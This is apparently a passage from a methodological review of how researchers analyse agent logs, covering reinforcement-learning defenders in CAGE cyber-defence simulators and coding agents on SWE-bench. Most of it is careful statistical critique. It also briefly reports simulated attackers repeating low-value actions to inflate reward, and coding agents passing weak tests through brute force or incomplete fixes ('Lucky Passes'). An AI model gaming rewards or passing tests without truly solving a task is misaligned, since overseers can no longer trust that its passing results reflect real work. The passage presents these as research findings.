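Another approach is to examine how much future reward the agent expects from each action. *Unveiling the Black Box* (Goel, Moore and colleagues, 2025) tracks these estimates in simulated attackers during training, partly because an attacker can repeat low-value actions that raise its reward without advancing the attack. If "remove" were only a default, its expected reward should be about the same as that of the other free actions when no intruder is present, and clearly higher when one is. Most of the leading competition entries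 used a training method that learns probabilities for actions instead of a value for each, so researchers would have to estimate these values by trying each action from the same state.

### Restores that look wasteful

Claypoole and colleagues also found that 65% to 70% of "restore" actions hit hosts where "remove" would have worked and lost fewer points. The agent may not have been able to tell which action was enough, because it may not see the attacker's level of access, which the analyst can see. According to the Alan Turing Institute's description, the agent's information about a host includes whether the simulator has detected a break-in, but has no entry for root access.

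As a rough calculation, suppose the agent detects a break-in on a server, and "remove" will fail with probability *p* because the attacker has root access. If the agent restores the server immediately, it loses 1 point. If it tries "remove" first, it loses nothing when that works. When that fails, it loses 1 point for the compromised server and another for restoring it on the next step. The expected loss from trying "remove" first is therefore 2*p*, which is less than 1 whenever *p* is below one half.

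If 65% to 70% of the restored hosts needed only "remove", *p* is about 0.30 to 0.35, and trying "remove" first would lose 0.6 to 0.7 points on average. On these figures, the agent does seem to restore too often. But the calculation assumes that the attacker makes no progress during the extra step and that the agent detects the failed removal. If each failure added a further penalty of 0.9 to 1.3 points on average, the advantage of trying "remove" first would disappear. The agent loses 10 points if the factory's server is disrupted, so a roughly one-in-ten chance of that after a failed removal would cancel the advantage. The finding shows that many restores were unnecessary in hindsight, but not that the agent had enough information to tell at the time.

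Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, had the same problem with CAGE Challenge 4, a later version of the game with a team of defending agents. The share of restores that counted as correct depended on whether they judged each restore by the true state or by the evidence available to the defender.

A higher share of correct restores did not guarantee a better score. With a scripted supervisor added to KEEP, one of the two standard defenders for this challenge, 65.2% of restores were correct by KEEP's own criterion, compared with 45.6% for KEEP alone. But when the supervisor issued orders without checking whether the agents were free, the score was 333 points worse. Nearly all of the loss came from the penalty for restoring.

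### Attempted, executed and effective actions

Actions in CAGE Challenge 4 can last several steps, and a restore takes five. If an agent receives another order during that time, the simulator discards it without an error message and records "sleep" instead. It still deducts a point if the discarded order was a restore. The log can therefore show "sleep" at a step where a restore was ordered and penalised.

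Rice and colleagues measured how often agents carried out the orders of a scripted supervisor facing a more aggressive attacker. KEEP's agents carried out only 60.5% of their orders, and the agents of H-MARL Expert, the other standard defender, carried out 35.8%. When the supervisor waited for agents to be free, both figures rose to about 99%.

Both defenders normally avoid the problem by checking whether an agent is busy. When the researchers switched off this check in H-MARL, its score fell by 146 points per episode, roughly doubling its losses. It still carried out the same actions at every step, so a log of executed actions would show no difference between the two versions.

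KEEP has a true default action. Its policy returns no action when an agent is busy, and another part of the program converts this to "monitor". An analyst who counted those entries as decisions to monitor the network would be wrongly attributing them to the policy.

Analysts of these games therefore need to distinguish between the actions an agent attempts, the ones the simulator executes and the ones that change the state as intended. In CAGE Challenge 2, the simulator executed most of the Cardiff agent's removals, but they did not change the state as intended. In CAGE Challenge 4, an action can fail before the simulator executes it.

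The names of actions can also be wrong. In *CybORG++*, the paper that accompanies the corrected simulator, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report that the original CAGE Challenge 2 misidentified one type of decoy as another. They think the simulator's bugs probably influenced the defenders' strategies. An earlier paper, *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023), provides some evidence for this. Its experiments reproduced a baseline agent's published performance in the competition version of the simulator but not in a patched version.

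### How turn order changes the counts

Even when every action is effective, the counts may reflect the game more than the agent. The clearest evidence is in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026), which used a simpler simulator called Yawning Titan. An attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 hosts, attacking in 90% of steps and doing nothing in the rest. The defender can scan the network, restore a host or place a decoy.

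Under one reward, which they call sparse, the defender gets a point for each step that ends with no host compromised, and nothing otherwise. Another reward subtracts points for compromised hosts and for certain actions, including 0.5 for restoring and 0.25 for placing a decoy. The researchers trained 25 agents for each combination of reward, network size and turn order, and tested each one for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. These are the average numbers of actions per episode, across all five network sizes:

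| Reward | Who moves first | Restore | Place decoy | Scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Attacker | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Sparse | Defender | 0.63 | 99.37 | 0 |
| Sparse | Alternates | 59.07 | 40.87 | 0.06 |
| With penalties | Attacker | 81.29 | 18.71 | 0 |
| With penalties | Defender | 41.07 | 57.96 | 0.98 |

The reward, the attacker's behaviour and the available actions are the same in both rows, and only the turn order differs. Yet a reader might conclude from the first row alone that the agents prefer repairing damage to preventing it, and from the second row alone that they prefer the opposite.

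The order of moves explains the reversal. If the attacker moves first, the defender can restore the host before the step ends and still collect its point. If the defender moves first, the attacker can compromise a restored host again within the same step, so a decoy works better. Each group of agents had learned the behaviour that its version of the game rewarded.

Each agent was trained and tested under only one turn order, so the results do not show whether an agent would switch actions if the order changed. An agent trained to restore might keep restoring even when that no longer worked. Testing each agent under the other order would show how much its choices depend on turn order.

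The averages also hide differences between agents. Each row averages 125 agents, 25 for each network size. Under the alternating order, an average of 59 restores and 41 decoys could mean that every agent used both, or that some agents nearly always restored and others nearly always placed decoys.

The experiment also shows that the timing of the state record matters. When the attacker moved first, agents with the sparse reward earned the full 100 points per episode, so no host was compromised at the end of any step. But Bates and colleagues counted compromised hosts during each step and found an average of 0.9. The attacker broke in nearly every time it tried, and the defender repaired the damage before the simulator calculated the reward. If an analyst checked the restores only against end-of-step states, every restore would seem to have been made when the network had no intruders.

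### How the reward changes the counts

Bates and colleagues also trained agents against the B-line attacker in MiniCAGE, a fast, corrected version of CAGE Challenge 2. Here the sparse reward gave a point when no host was compromised and the attacker was still in the part of the network with ordinary users' computers. The standard reward was the one used in the competition.

| Average actions per 100 steps | Sparse reward | Standard reward |
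|---|---|---|
| Restore a user's computer | 62.93 | 16.31 |
| Restore an enterprise server | 3.01 | 57.36 |
| Restore the factory's server | 0.38 | 11.91 |
| All restores | 66.33 | 85.58 |
| All removals | 15.39 | 3.34 |

Both groups restored hosts more often than they took any other action, so a chart of action types would make them look fairly similar. But the agents with the sparse reward mostly restored users' computers, and the others mostly restored enterprise servers. The standard reward probably caused this difference. It subtracts 1 point for a restore but only 0.1 points for each step that a user's computer is compromised. On these penalties alone, restoring a user's computer takes ten steps to make up for the lost point, compared with one step for an enterprise server.

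Agents trained with the standard reward also restored more often, although it was the only reward that penalised restoring. The penalty for an action is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will use it, because the penalty also affects what happens elsewhere in the network.

These results also complicate the explanation that the Cardiff agent used "remove" as a default because it carried no penalty. The standard reward does not penalise "remove", yet the MiniCAGE agents used it in only about 3% of steps, compared with 56% for the Cardiff agent. The comparison is rough because the agents differed in training and the simulator had changed. The MiniCAGE agents also performed much worse, losing about 99 points per 100-step episode, while the competition's top-listed entry lost about 14 against the same attacker in the original simulator. They may therefore have had far fewer quiet steps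 in which to use a default action.

### Charts of action shares

Researchers often present action counts as charts. Kiely and colleagues drew radar charts for the competition entries, with one spoke for each type of action and its share marked along the spoke. They used these charts to describe one leading agent as relying on inspection and removal, and two others as relying on decoys. The Cardiff figures show why such descriptions need checking against the hosts' states. Kiely and colleagues also warn that two agents with very similar charts may have different strategies, because the charts contain no information about states.

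They also found that decoys made up a larger share of one agent's actions in shorter episodes, and suggested that the best strategy may change later in an episode. That suggestion is reasonable, but the larger share does not show that the agent adapts to the length of the episode. An agent that always places ten decoys at the start and then does other things will spend 33% of its actions on decoys in a 30-step episode and 10% in a 100-step one.

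Tholl, El Mezouar and Al Mallah (2026), in *CybORGView*, present a tool that draws a pie chart of the defender's actions in a chosen episode. They recommend it for spotting imbalances and collapsed policies, where the agent has got stuck on one or a few actions. The chart is useful for this because a developer can see at a glance that an agent never places a decoy, and then investigate. But a lopsided chart can also reflect a good policy. In Yawning Titan, the agents that restored a host at every step were playing optimally when the attacker moved first. Nor does a balanced chart prove skill, since the trained and random StarCraft agents described earlier used many types of order at similar rates.

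CybORGView also has a step-by-step view, which shows the network as the defender perceives it beside its true state and is more useful for explaining an unexpected count. A developer could look at some of the steps where an agent chose "remove" and see whether there was an intruder, whether the agent had any sign of one, and what the attacker did next. The developer would have to count these cases over many episodes to find out how common each one is. A chart could then divide each action's share by the state of its target. For the Cardiff agent, "remove" would still take up more than half of the chart, but only a tiny part of that share would be steps where removal could work.

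## Comparing successful and failed runs of coding agents

Benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) for coding agents usually come with tests that the agent's changes must pass, so researchers can sort thousands of logs into successes and failures and look for behaviour that is more common in one group. The agents in this section are all language-model agents, and most worked on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects.

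### Longer runs and repeated fixes

Bouzenia and Pradel took 40 runs from each of three agents, about 10 successful and 30 failed. For one of the agents, RepairAgent, the failed runs averaged 40 iterations and the successful ones 22. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* compares three agents on two versions of SWE-bench. In all six comparisons, the failed runs were also longer on average, by 12.6% to 82.5%, and the paper suggests stopping long runs early to save computation.

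Some of this gap comes from the rules for when an agent stops. RepairAgent runs until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 iterations, so nearly every failed run lasts 40 iterations. AutoCodeRover stops once it has applied a patch (a set of changes to the code), and its successful and failed runs had similar average lengths.

Bouzenia and Pradel also compared how often each agent's 11 or 12 most frequent 4-grams occurred in successful and failed runs. RepairAgent's successful runs tended to alternate between writing a fix and exploring or explaining the code, while its failed runs contained long strings of consecutive fixes. These strings could cause failure, or they could result from it, since a run without a working fix by iteration 22 has 18 more iterations in which to write fixes.

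The same problem affects the finding about mismatches between the agent's written thoughts and its actions. Only 1 of RepairAgent's 10 successful runs contained a mismatch, compared with 12 of its 30 failed runs. If every iteration had the agent's overall 1.4% chance of a mismatch, 27% of 22-iteration runs and 43% of 40-iteration runs would contain at least one. The sample is also small. If outcomes were unrelated to mismatches, a gap at least this large in this direction would still appear about 8% of the time.

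### Testing thousands of patterns

Bouzenia and Pradel report no significance tests for their patterns, but adding tests would introduce false positives. If an analyst tested all 4,096 possible 4-grams of eight symbols at the 5% threshold and none were related to success, about 205 would still appear significant by chance. With thirteen symbols, about 1,428 would.

Fewer patterns would pass in a small sample, because rare ones cannot reach the threshold. With 10 successes and 30 failures, a pattern that occurs in two runs has a probability of (10/40) × (9/39), or 5.8%, of occurring only in successes by chance. For a pattern that occurs in three runs, the probability is 1.2%. A pattern that occurs only in failures would have to appear in at least ten of them to pass the same one-sided test. Such a sample is therefore poor for detecting the rare warning signs of failure that developers often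 want to find.

Statisticians have several ways of correcting for many tests:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 4,096 patterns the new threshold is about 0.000012. In the sample above, a pattern absent from every failure would have to appear in at least seven of the ten successes to pass.
- The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the patterns reported. The analyst sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is at most 0.05 × *k* ÷ *m*, and keeps the first *k* patterns.
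- In a permutation test, the analyst shuffles the labels "success" and "failure" among the runs many times and notes the strongest difference each time. A pattern counts only if it beats the strongest difference in 95% of the shuffles. This suits n-grams, because neighbouring ones overlap and their tests are not independent.
- The analyst can also search for patterns in half of the tasks and test only the promising ones on the other half.

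In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção compared 12 tasks that no agent solved with 25 that every agent solved, all of which needed only small patches. Of the 90 task features they tested, five were significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce 4.5 on average. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction would probably keep only the two strongest, which both measure how many tests a correct fix has to turn from failing to passing.

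These corrections account for chance differences but not for confounders such as task difficulty, which can produce a large and highly significant difference. Shuffling labels only among runs on the same task would help control for difficulty, but not for differences between agents.

### Holding the agent fixed, then the task

Mehtiyev and Assunção's main analysis covers 9,374 runs by 19 agents on 500 tasks. Each agent combines one of 14 language models with one of 8 frameworks, the programs that supply the model with tools and instructions. Nearly every agent attempted every task once, so the researchers could compare successes with failures in two ways.

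The first comparison was between each agent's own successful and failed runs across all tasks. For each of the 19 agents, the failed runs were longer than the successful ones, by between 14.0% and 111.9%. This agrees with the earlier studies.

They then compared successful and failed runs on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others failed. On these tasks, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps compared with 39.6 for failed runs. Successes were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%).

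An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true:

| | Easy task | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick agent | 20 steps, success | 30 steps, failure | 40 steps, failure |
| Thorough agent | 30 steps, success | 40 steps, success | 50 steps, failure |

Both agents took more steps when they failed than when they succeeded. The quick agent's failures averaged 35 steps, and its one success took 20. The thorough agent's one failure took 50 steps, and its successes averaged 35. But on the medium task, the only one where one agent succeeded and the other failed, the success took 40 steps and the failure took 30.

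In this example, the outcome has no effect on the length of a run. Each level of difficulty adds 10 steps, and the thorough agent always takes 10 more steps than the quick one. An agent's failed runs look longer than its successful ones because they happen on harder tasks. When the two agents are compared on the same task, the successful runs look longer because the more capable agent happens to be the slower one.

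The real data fit the first half of this explanation well, since all 19 agents took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. The comparison within agents also includes 55 tasks that no agent solved, which contribute only failures, and 29 that every agent solved, which contribute only successes.

The second comparison removes differences between tasks but, as Mehtiyev and Assunção acknowledge, introduces differences between agents. If stronger models tend to run in frameworks that take more steps, successful runs will be longer whether or not the extra steps help, so the comparison does not show that longer runs are better.

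An analyst could account for both at once by fitting

length = (agent effect) + (task effect) + β × (1 if the run succeeded, 0 if not).

In the invented table, β is exactly zero. Mehtiyev and Assunção do not report this calculation, though their data would allow it. Another option is to compare repeated runs of one model on one task, as Lee (2026) did in *Capable but Unreliable* for 515 model-task combinations with mixed outcomes.

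The reversal weakens the case for stopping long runs early. Run length partly reflects task difficulty, so a fixed cut-off would mostly stop runs on hard tasks, including some that would have succeeded.

### Symbols that include the result

Two runs of almost the same length can also have different outcomes. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same framework to work on the same bug in Django, a tool for building websites. The bug needed a one-line fix. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in 37 steps, while the one using GPT-4 failed after 36.

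The comparison uses thirteen symbols, each combining an action with its result. A clean edit gets one symbol, and an edit that causes a syntax error (code the computer cannot parse) gets another. Tests that pass, fail or crash also get separate symbols. The Claude run has one clean edit followed by several rounds of checking. The GPT-4 run has 28 edits with syntax errors, and the agent never ran the project's tests.

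A single symbol for "edit" would have been enough to show that one agent edited far more than the other. But many edits can also mean steady progress through a large change, and recording the syntax errors rules out that explanation.

However, these symbols include part of the outcome in the description of the behaviour. If successful runs contain more passed tests than failed runs do, this may only mean that working code passes tests. The agent's own tests differ from the benchmark's, but they are similar enough that this pattern only weakly explains success. An analyst can reduce the problem by looking only at the early part of each run.

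Symbols of this kind also don't show mistakes that produce no error message. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the best agent's runs on the 12 small tasks that no agent solved. The agent found the right file every time and edited it in 10 of the 12. In one task, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user on a high-resolution screen saved and reloaded it. The agent edited four files to try to stop the screen software from doubling the value, but the correct fix was three lines that saved the original value. The agent's fixes on these tasks ran and passed its own tests, so the thirteen symbols would record a sensible search, a clean edit and a passed test, as they might for a successful run.

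The right symbol can also depend on what happened earlier in the run. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) counts reading a file as exploration, but if the agent has already edited that file, it counts reading it as checking. In that study, labelling by tool name alone put 70% to 80% of states into one category, because agents do so many different things through the terminal.

### Does reading first lead to success?

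Mehtiyev and Assunção's main positive claim is that the structure of a run is a better guide to success than its length. Agents that read more of the code before their first edit solved more tasks (rank correlation +0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on checking (+0.50). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78).

These correlations compare agents with each other, so each is based on 19 data points. A rough 95% confidence interval for the +0.68 correlation is 0.33 to 0.87, and even this assumes the agents are independent, although several share a model. The study design includes applying the two controlled comparisons to the symbols as well as to length, but the results reported for reading, editing and checking are all correlations across agents.

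The model's capability confounds the link between reading before editing and success. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately and solved 15.1% of tasks. Agents using the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 made their first edit after about nine steps and solved more than 78%. The newer model probably reads more first, but it is also better at understanding what it reads and at writing the fix. Within a single framework, changing the model moved the success rate by as much as 51.5 percentage points.

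The formula for a partial correlation shows how strong this confounder would need to be. If *x* is early reading, *y* is success and *z* is capability, the correlation that remains after accounting for capability is

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏 *r*ᵧ𝓏) ÷ √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

If capability correlated 0.80 with early reading and 0.85 with success, the numerator of the partial correlation would be 0.68 − 0.80 × 0.85 = 0, and capability would account for the whole relationship between early reading and success. Nobody has measured these two correlations for the 19 agents, but neither value would be surprising.

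Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that each agent waited about the same number of steps before its first edit, whether the task needed a small patch or a large one. They conclude that agents use fixed strategies. If so, the timing of the first edit is unlikely to explain why an agent solves one task and fails another. However, the longest average waits are about 9.5 steps, which suggests that the measure may be capped at ten. If it is, an agent that read for 12 steps on simple tasks and 40 on complex ones would appear to behave the same way on both.

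The correlation could still be useful for prediction. If the log of an unfamiliar agent shows that it starts editing at once, a reader has some reason to expect a low success rate. To find out whether reading first helps, researchers would have to make the same model read for longer before editing and see whether it solves more tasks.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that changed the instructions about writing tests while keeping the model and the 500 tasks the same. Gemini 3 Pro solved 366 tasks when encouraged to write tests, compared with 371 before. Discouraging two other models from writing tests lowered their success rates by 2.6 and 1.8 percentage points but sharply reduced the resources they used.

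These effects are much smaller than the differences between agents, which suggests that most of the correlation between checking and success comes from something else. But the experiment did not measure quick checks typed directly into the terminal or runs of the project's existing tests, so it shows that writing new test files matters little for these models but doesn't show how much checking in general matters.

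### An agent that seems never to test

One agent, which combines the Trae framework with a model called Doubao, does not fit the correlation between checking and success. It solved 78.5% of tasks, the second-highest rate of the 19 agents, but only 0.1% of its steps are labelled as checking. If its runs averaged 40 steps, that would be about 20 checks in 500 runs.

Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that the model writes correct patches without needing tests. This is possible, but the agents with success rates closest to the model's checked their work often, and the top agent spent 39.3% of its steps checking.

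Alternatively, the labelling rules may have missed the framework's tests. The rules search each logged action and result for particular text, such as a script name that begins with "reproduce". If a framework runs tests through a tool whose name isn't covered by the rules, all of those tests could be labelled "general". Sahoo and colleagues wrote their rules for the OpenHands framework and warn that the rules may need changes before scores from other frameworks are comparable. The framework with no labelled tests could also have run them outside the logged part of the run.

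Mehtiyev and Assunção report classification failures in only 18 of 9,374 runs, so the program could process nearly all of them. It may still have mislabelled some tests, because a wrong label would not necessarily cause such a failure.

Based on the published ranks, this one agent accounts for about half of the disagreement between the ranking by checking and the ranking by success. Leaving it out would raise the correlation from 0.50 to about 0.73. If the agent's label is wrong, the published correlation understates the link between checking and success. If the label is right, a top agent can succeed without visible checking, which is strong evidence that checking is not necessary.

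A researcher could check this quickly by searching the agent's raw logs for typical test output, counting its steps labelled "general", and comparing the agent with the other Trae agent in the sample, which uses different models. Reading twenty of the runs might be enough.

Sahoo and colleagues checked their own labels in this way. Five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions and agreed on 192. The automatic labels matched 93.8% of the agreed labels, and most errors involved reading files after an edit. Such a test needs to include every framework in the study, because a rule can be accurate on average and still fail completely for one agent.

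### Actions that failures share with successes

An action can be common in failed runs without being a mistake. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, the agents edited the right files in 92% to 97% of their successful runs and 59% to 81% of their failed ones. A summary of the failed runs alone would list editing the right files among their most typical features.

*PEARL* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for training language-model agents by reinforcement learning. The program creates pairs of runs that share the same history and then split, with one doing better than the other. It finds where they first differ and groups similar decisions, keeping separate collections for the better and the worse runs. It then penalises decisions that belong to a recurring group from the worse runs.

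Before adding the penalty, the program discards any group from the worse runs whose centre falls inside a group from the better runs. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone apps that the agent operates by writing code, one discarded group consisted of looking up how the app stores relationships between contacts. Agents did this both in successful runs and in runs that later failed for other reasons. In one failed run, the agent rejected 13 of 14 payment requests, apparently because it changed the list while still paging through it. In a simulated household, the discarded action was opening a closed cabinet to look for a cup.

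One group of decisions that passed the filter involved calling a phone's alarm function without logging in first, which always produced an error in the examples Yang and colleagues checked. They note that passing the filter does not prove that a decision caused the failure. Another group passed only because no group from the better runs had formed yet.

The agent trained with the filter completed 57.7% of AppWorld's normal tasks and 31.0% of its harder ones, compared with 52.6% and 28.0% without it. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the gaps are several times larger than the variation between three runs of the full method, so the improvement is probably real.

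The filter describes behaviour rather crudely, because it can discard a decision that is ten times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. If Yang and colleagues wanted a summary as well as a training method, they could report how common each decision is in failed and in successful runs.

Names can also cause confusion. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) pooled runs by five models, grouped similar steps within each task, and called the groups with the worst outcomes "traps". Annotators examined 50 traps and judged 36% to be exploration and 16% to be productive progress. Productive progress was more common in the groups with the best outcomes, at 34%. But "trap" suggests that the agent did something wrong, and the annotators found nothing wrong in about half of the traps.

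### Runs that may have passed by luck

The successful runs can also be a mixed group. An agent might pass the tests by trying one change after another until something works, or by writing a partial fix that the tests are too weak to catch. Developers often train new models on runs that passed, so they have a practical reason to care how a run passed.

Sahoo and colleagues looked for such cases among 1,136 passing runs by eight models in the OpenHands framework. For each of 47 tasks, they merged several passing runs into a branching diagram of routes that had worked. They then scored each run against a diagram built from other runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends on how much of a known route the run covered and how steadily it moved from exploring to editing to checking. Passing runs that scored below 47 were "Lucky Passes". There were 122 of them, or 10.7%, and a program sorted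 them into five types:

| Type | Runs | What the program detected |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 42 | many wasted steps in a disordered sequence |
| Incomplete fix | 41 | few of the edits found in other passing runs |
| Minimal and unverified | 19 | a short run with no checking |
| Different but valid | 15 | an unusual route that worked |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | a very long and unfocused run |

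The fourth type, as its name indicates, should not be counted as luck, and excluding it lowers the share to 9.4%. The second type is the most worrying, but the program identified it by comparing each run with other runs, and a small, correct fix in an unusual place might look the same. Stronger tests would show which of the 41 patches are incomplete.

The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. In a pilot study, Sahoo and colleagues found that a score of 46.4 best separated passing runs from failing ones. They rounded it up to 47 and applied it to a different scoring formula, which adds 10 points to every passing run. A higher or lower cut-off would change the share of Lucky Passes, so 10.7% is better read as the size of the group with the least orderly runs than as a measure of how often agents get lucky.

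Part of the score measures what they call coherence:

(forward moves) ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − share of blind retries).

An agent that explores, edits and checks gets 1 on this measure, and so does one that explores, edits and stops without checking. If the check reveals a problem and the agent explores, edits and checks again, four of its five moves are forward and it gets 0.8. An agent that finds its own mistake therefore does worse on this measure than one that never checks, although other parts of the score can penalise the missing check.

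The share of Lucky Passes ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Task difficulty could again be a confounder, because the models did not solve the same tasks and ten of the 47 tasks account for 63.1% of the Lucky Passes. Sahoo and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 22 tasks that all eight models solved at least once, and the models' ranking by average score stayed the same. The differences between models are unlikely to come only from which tasks they solved.

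A low-scoring pass may not be lucky in the ordinary sense, because an untidy method can still be reliable. If such passes are lucky, they should be hard to repeat. The full dataset has 2,614 runs for 480 combinations of model and task, or more than five per combination on average, so Sahoo and colleagues could test whether a model that passes a task with a low score is less likely to pass it on its other attempts.

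## Restarting agents to test whether a labelled step mattered

Even a matched comparison of successful and failed runs shows only which behaviours accompany success. The log of a failed run records only what happened after each step, so it cannot show whether the agent would have succeeded if it had acted differently at step 6, or even if it had continued from step 6 a second time. Language-model agents usually choose their words partly at random, so a second try from the same point can end differently. Researchers can therefore rebuild the situation after a given step, let the agent continue many times, and count the successes.

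### Prefix value

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, call the chance of success from a given step the prefix value:

*V*(*h*ₜ) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from *h*ₜ with its remaining steps,

where *h*ₜ is everything that has happened up to step *t*. The drop at step *t* is *V*(*h*ₜ₋₁) − *V*(*h*ₜ).

Here is an invented curve for a failed episode of the maze game, with some steps grouped together:

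| What the agent does | Chance of success afterwards | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0.6 | |
| Collects a coin | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bumps into a wall | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Walks down a long corridor, away from the key | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Tries the locked door | 0.1 | 0 |
| Wanders until its steps run out | 0 | 0.1 |

The drops add up to 0.6, the chance of success at the start. Someone reading the log would probably blame the failure on the attempt to open the locked door, but by then the agent had already wasted the steps it needed on a series of plain moves, which many coding schemes would filter out.

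The drop measures an action against what this agent usually does from the same point, not against the best possible action, so the test can miss a harmful habit. If the agent always walked down the corridor after bumping into the wall, its chance of success would already be 0.1 before it set off, and there would be no drop at the corridor.

### Forty-seven failed runs

Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B and could take up to 100 steps per run. It solved 77 tasks in all eight runs and 28 in none. The researchers studied failed runs from the 21 tasks that it solved between two and six times. On a task the agent almost never solves, a bad step can barely lower the chance of success.

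To restart a run, they re-executed its recorded commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment and checked that every result matched the log. They ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), and more wherever the chance of success fell sharply. They also ran at least 16 on each side of every step a judge had labelled as a mistake. In total, they ran 15,576 continuations for the 47 failed runs, or about 331 each.

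One of these runs concerned the spacing of subfigures in Matplotlib. When restarted after step 5, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations. At step 6, it searched for files because it wrongly believed that the fault was in another part of the code. The search was harmless, but the agent failed in all 32 continuations restarted after that step. Three judges blamed step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full. The fourth blamed step 49, a test run that passed.

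### Where the labels fell

The four judges were language models from OpenAI. Each read the logs of the 47 failed runs and ten successful ones, and named the earliest mistake or said there was none. Claude Opus 5.5 and one human software engineer labelled 40 of these runs.

| Labeller | "No mistake" in failed runs | Mistake found in successful runs | Labels checked that showed no drop |
|---|---|---|---|
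| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

The four judges labelled 162 steps in the failed runs, and the chance of success did not drop at 107 of them (66%). Only 7 of the judges' 188 answers, which include answers of "no mistake", named the decisive step, where the chance of success dropped most.

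The second result is weaker evidence against the labels than it looks, because in 30 of the 47 runs the agent's chance of success fell gradually and no single step accounted for most of the loss. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of their own procedure, it picked out the same decisive step only 28% of the time. The two GPT-6 judges came within three steps of the decisive step in 32% of runs. On average, 16% of a run's total loss fell within one step of their labels, compared with 4% for a step chosen at random. Their labels therefore contain some information about where a run went wrong, but not enough to identify the step.

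The 66% figure is stronger evidence because it does not depend on finding a decisive step, but it does not show that two-thirds of the labelled steps were harmless. Of the 162 labels, 43 came after the chance of success had fallen close to zero, when it could hardly fall further. Small drops are also easy to miss. If a step lowered the chance of success from 30% to 20%, a comparison of 16 continuations on each side would show no drop about a third of the time. It would miss a fall from 40% to 10% only about 3% of the time. Since only 9 of the 162 labels showed a drop of 20 points or more, few of the labelled steps can have greatly lowered the chance of success.

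Part of the mismatch may come from the judges' instructions, which defined an error as a "state-changing Thought or Action" that was wrong given the evidence available. Yet 81% of the decisive steps were reads, which change no files. Edits made up 6% of the decisive steps but received 31% of the judges' labels. A judge who followed the instructions closely might well pass over the search at step 6 of the Matplotlib run and label a later step, where the agent acted on its mistaken belief. The judges also had to say whether a step was wrong, and a wrong step that the agent nearly always takes will show no drop.

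The labellers often disagreed. GPT-5.5 and o3, the most similar pair of distinct judges, gave the same answer for 21 of 57 runs, including 14 of the 47 failed ones. The two GPT-6 judges agreed on 52 of 57, but they are so alike that they should probably count as one opinion. The human and Claude Opus 5.5 agreed on 15 of 30 runs.

The human annotator seldom found mistakes in successful runs, but this did not make the annotator's labels for failed runs reliable. The researchers had chosen which steps to test based on the judges' answers, so they could check only 10 of the human's 23 labels, and five of those showed no drop. One annotator and ten labels are too few to compare people with models.

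### Does restarting at the right place help?

Shen and colleagues also estimated what a program would gain by restarting the agent from scratch. Their restart point is the first step at which a fresh run, limited to the steps that remain, has at least a 10-point better chance than continuing. The table gives the estimated success rate under different rules:

| When to restart | Failed runs only | All runs |
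|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.44 |
| At the measured restart point | 0.29 | 0.57 |
| At GPT-6.1 Sol's label | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| At GPT-6 Astra's label | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| At GPT-5.5's label | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| At o3's label | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Always at step 10 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Restarting at the measured point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at a judge's label lowered it. But on failed runs alone, restarting at the GPT-6 judges' labels did slightly better than restarting at the measured point. Their labels did worse overall because these judges also found mistakes in most successful runs, and restarting those runs would lose successes. The researchers had curves only for failed runs, so they assumed that a program using prefix values would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The 0.57 therefore partly reflects the value of knowing which runs are failing, which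 a real program would have to work out during the run.

The researchers then tested the restarts with eight fresh runs for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point, 240 in total. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 cases, the restart point was step 0, where restarting and continuing are the same thing, so any predicted gain came from chance. In the other 17 cases, the fresh runs succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. The true gap is probably a little smaller, because the researchers selected points where their estimates for continuing were low, but the result is still good evidence that the curves identify runs that are likely to fail.

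### What limits the method

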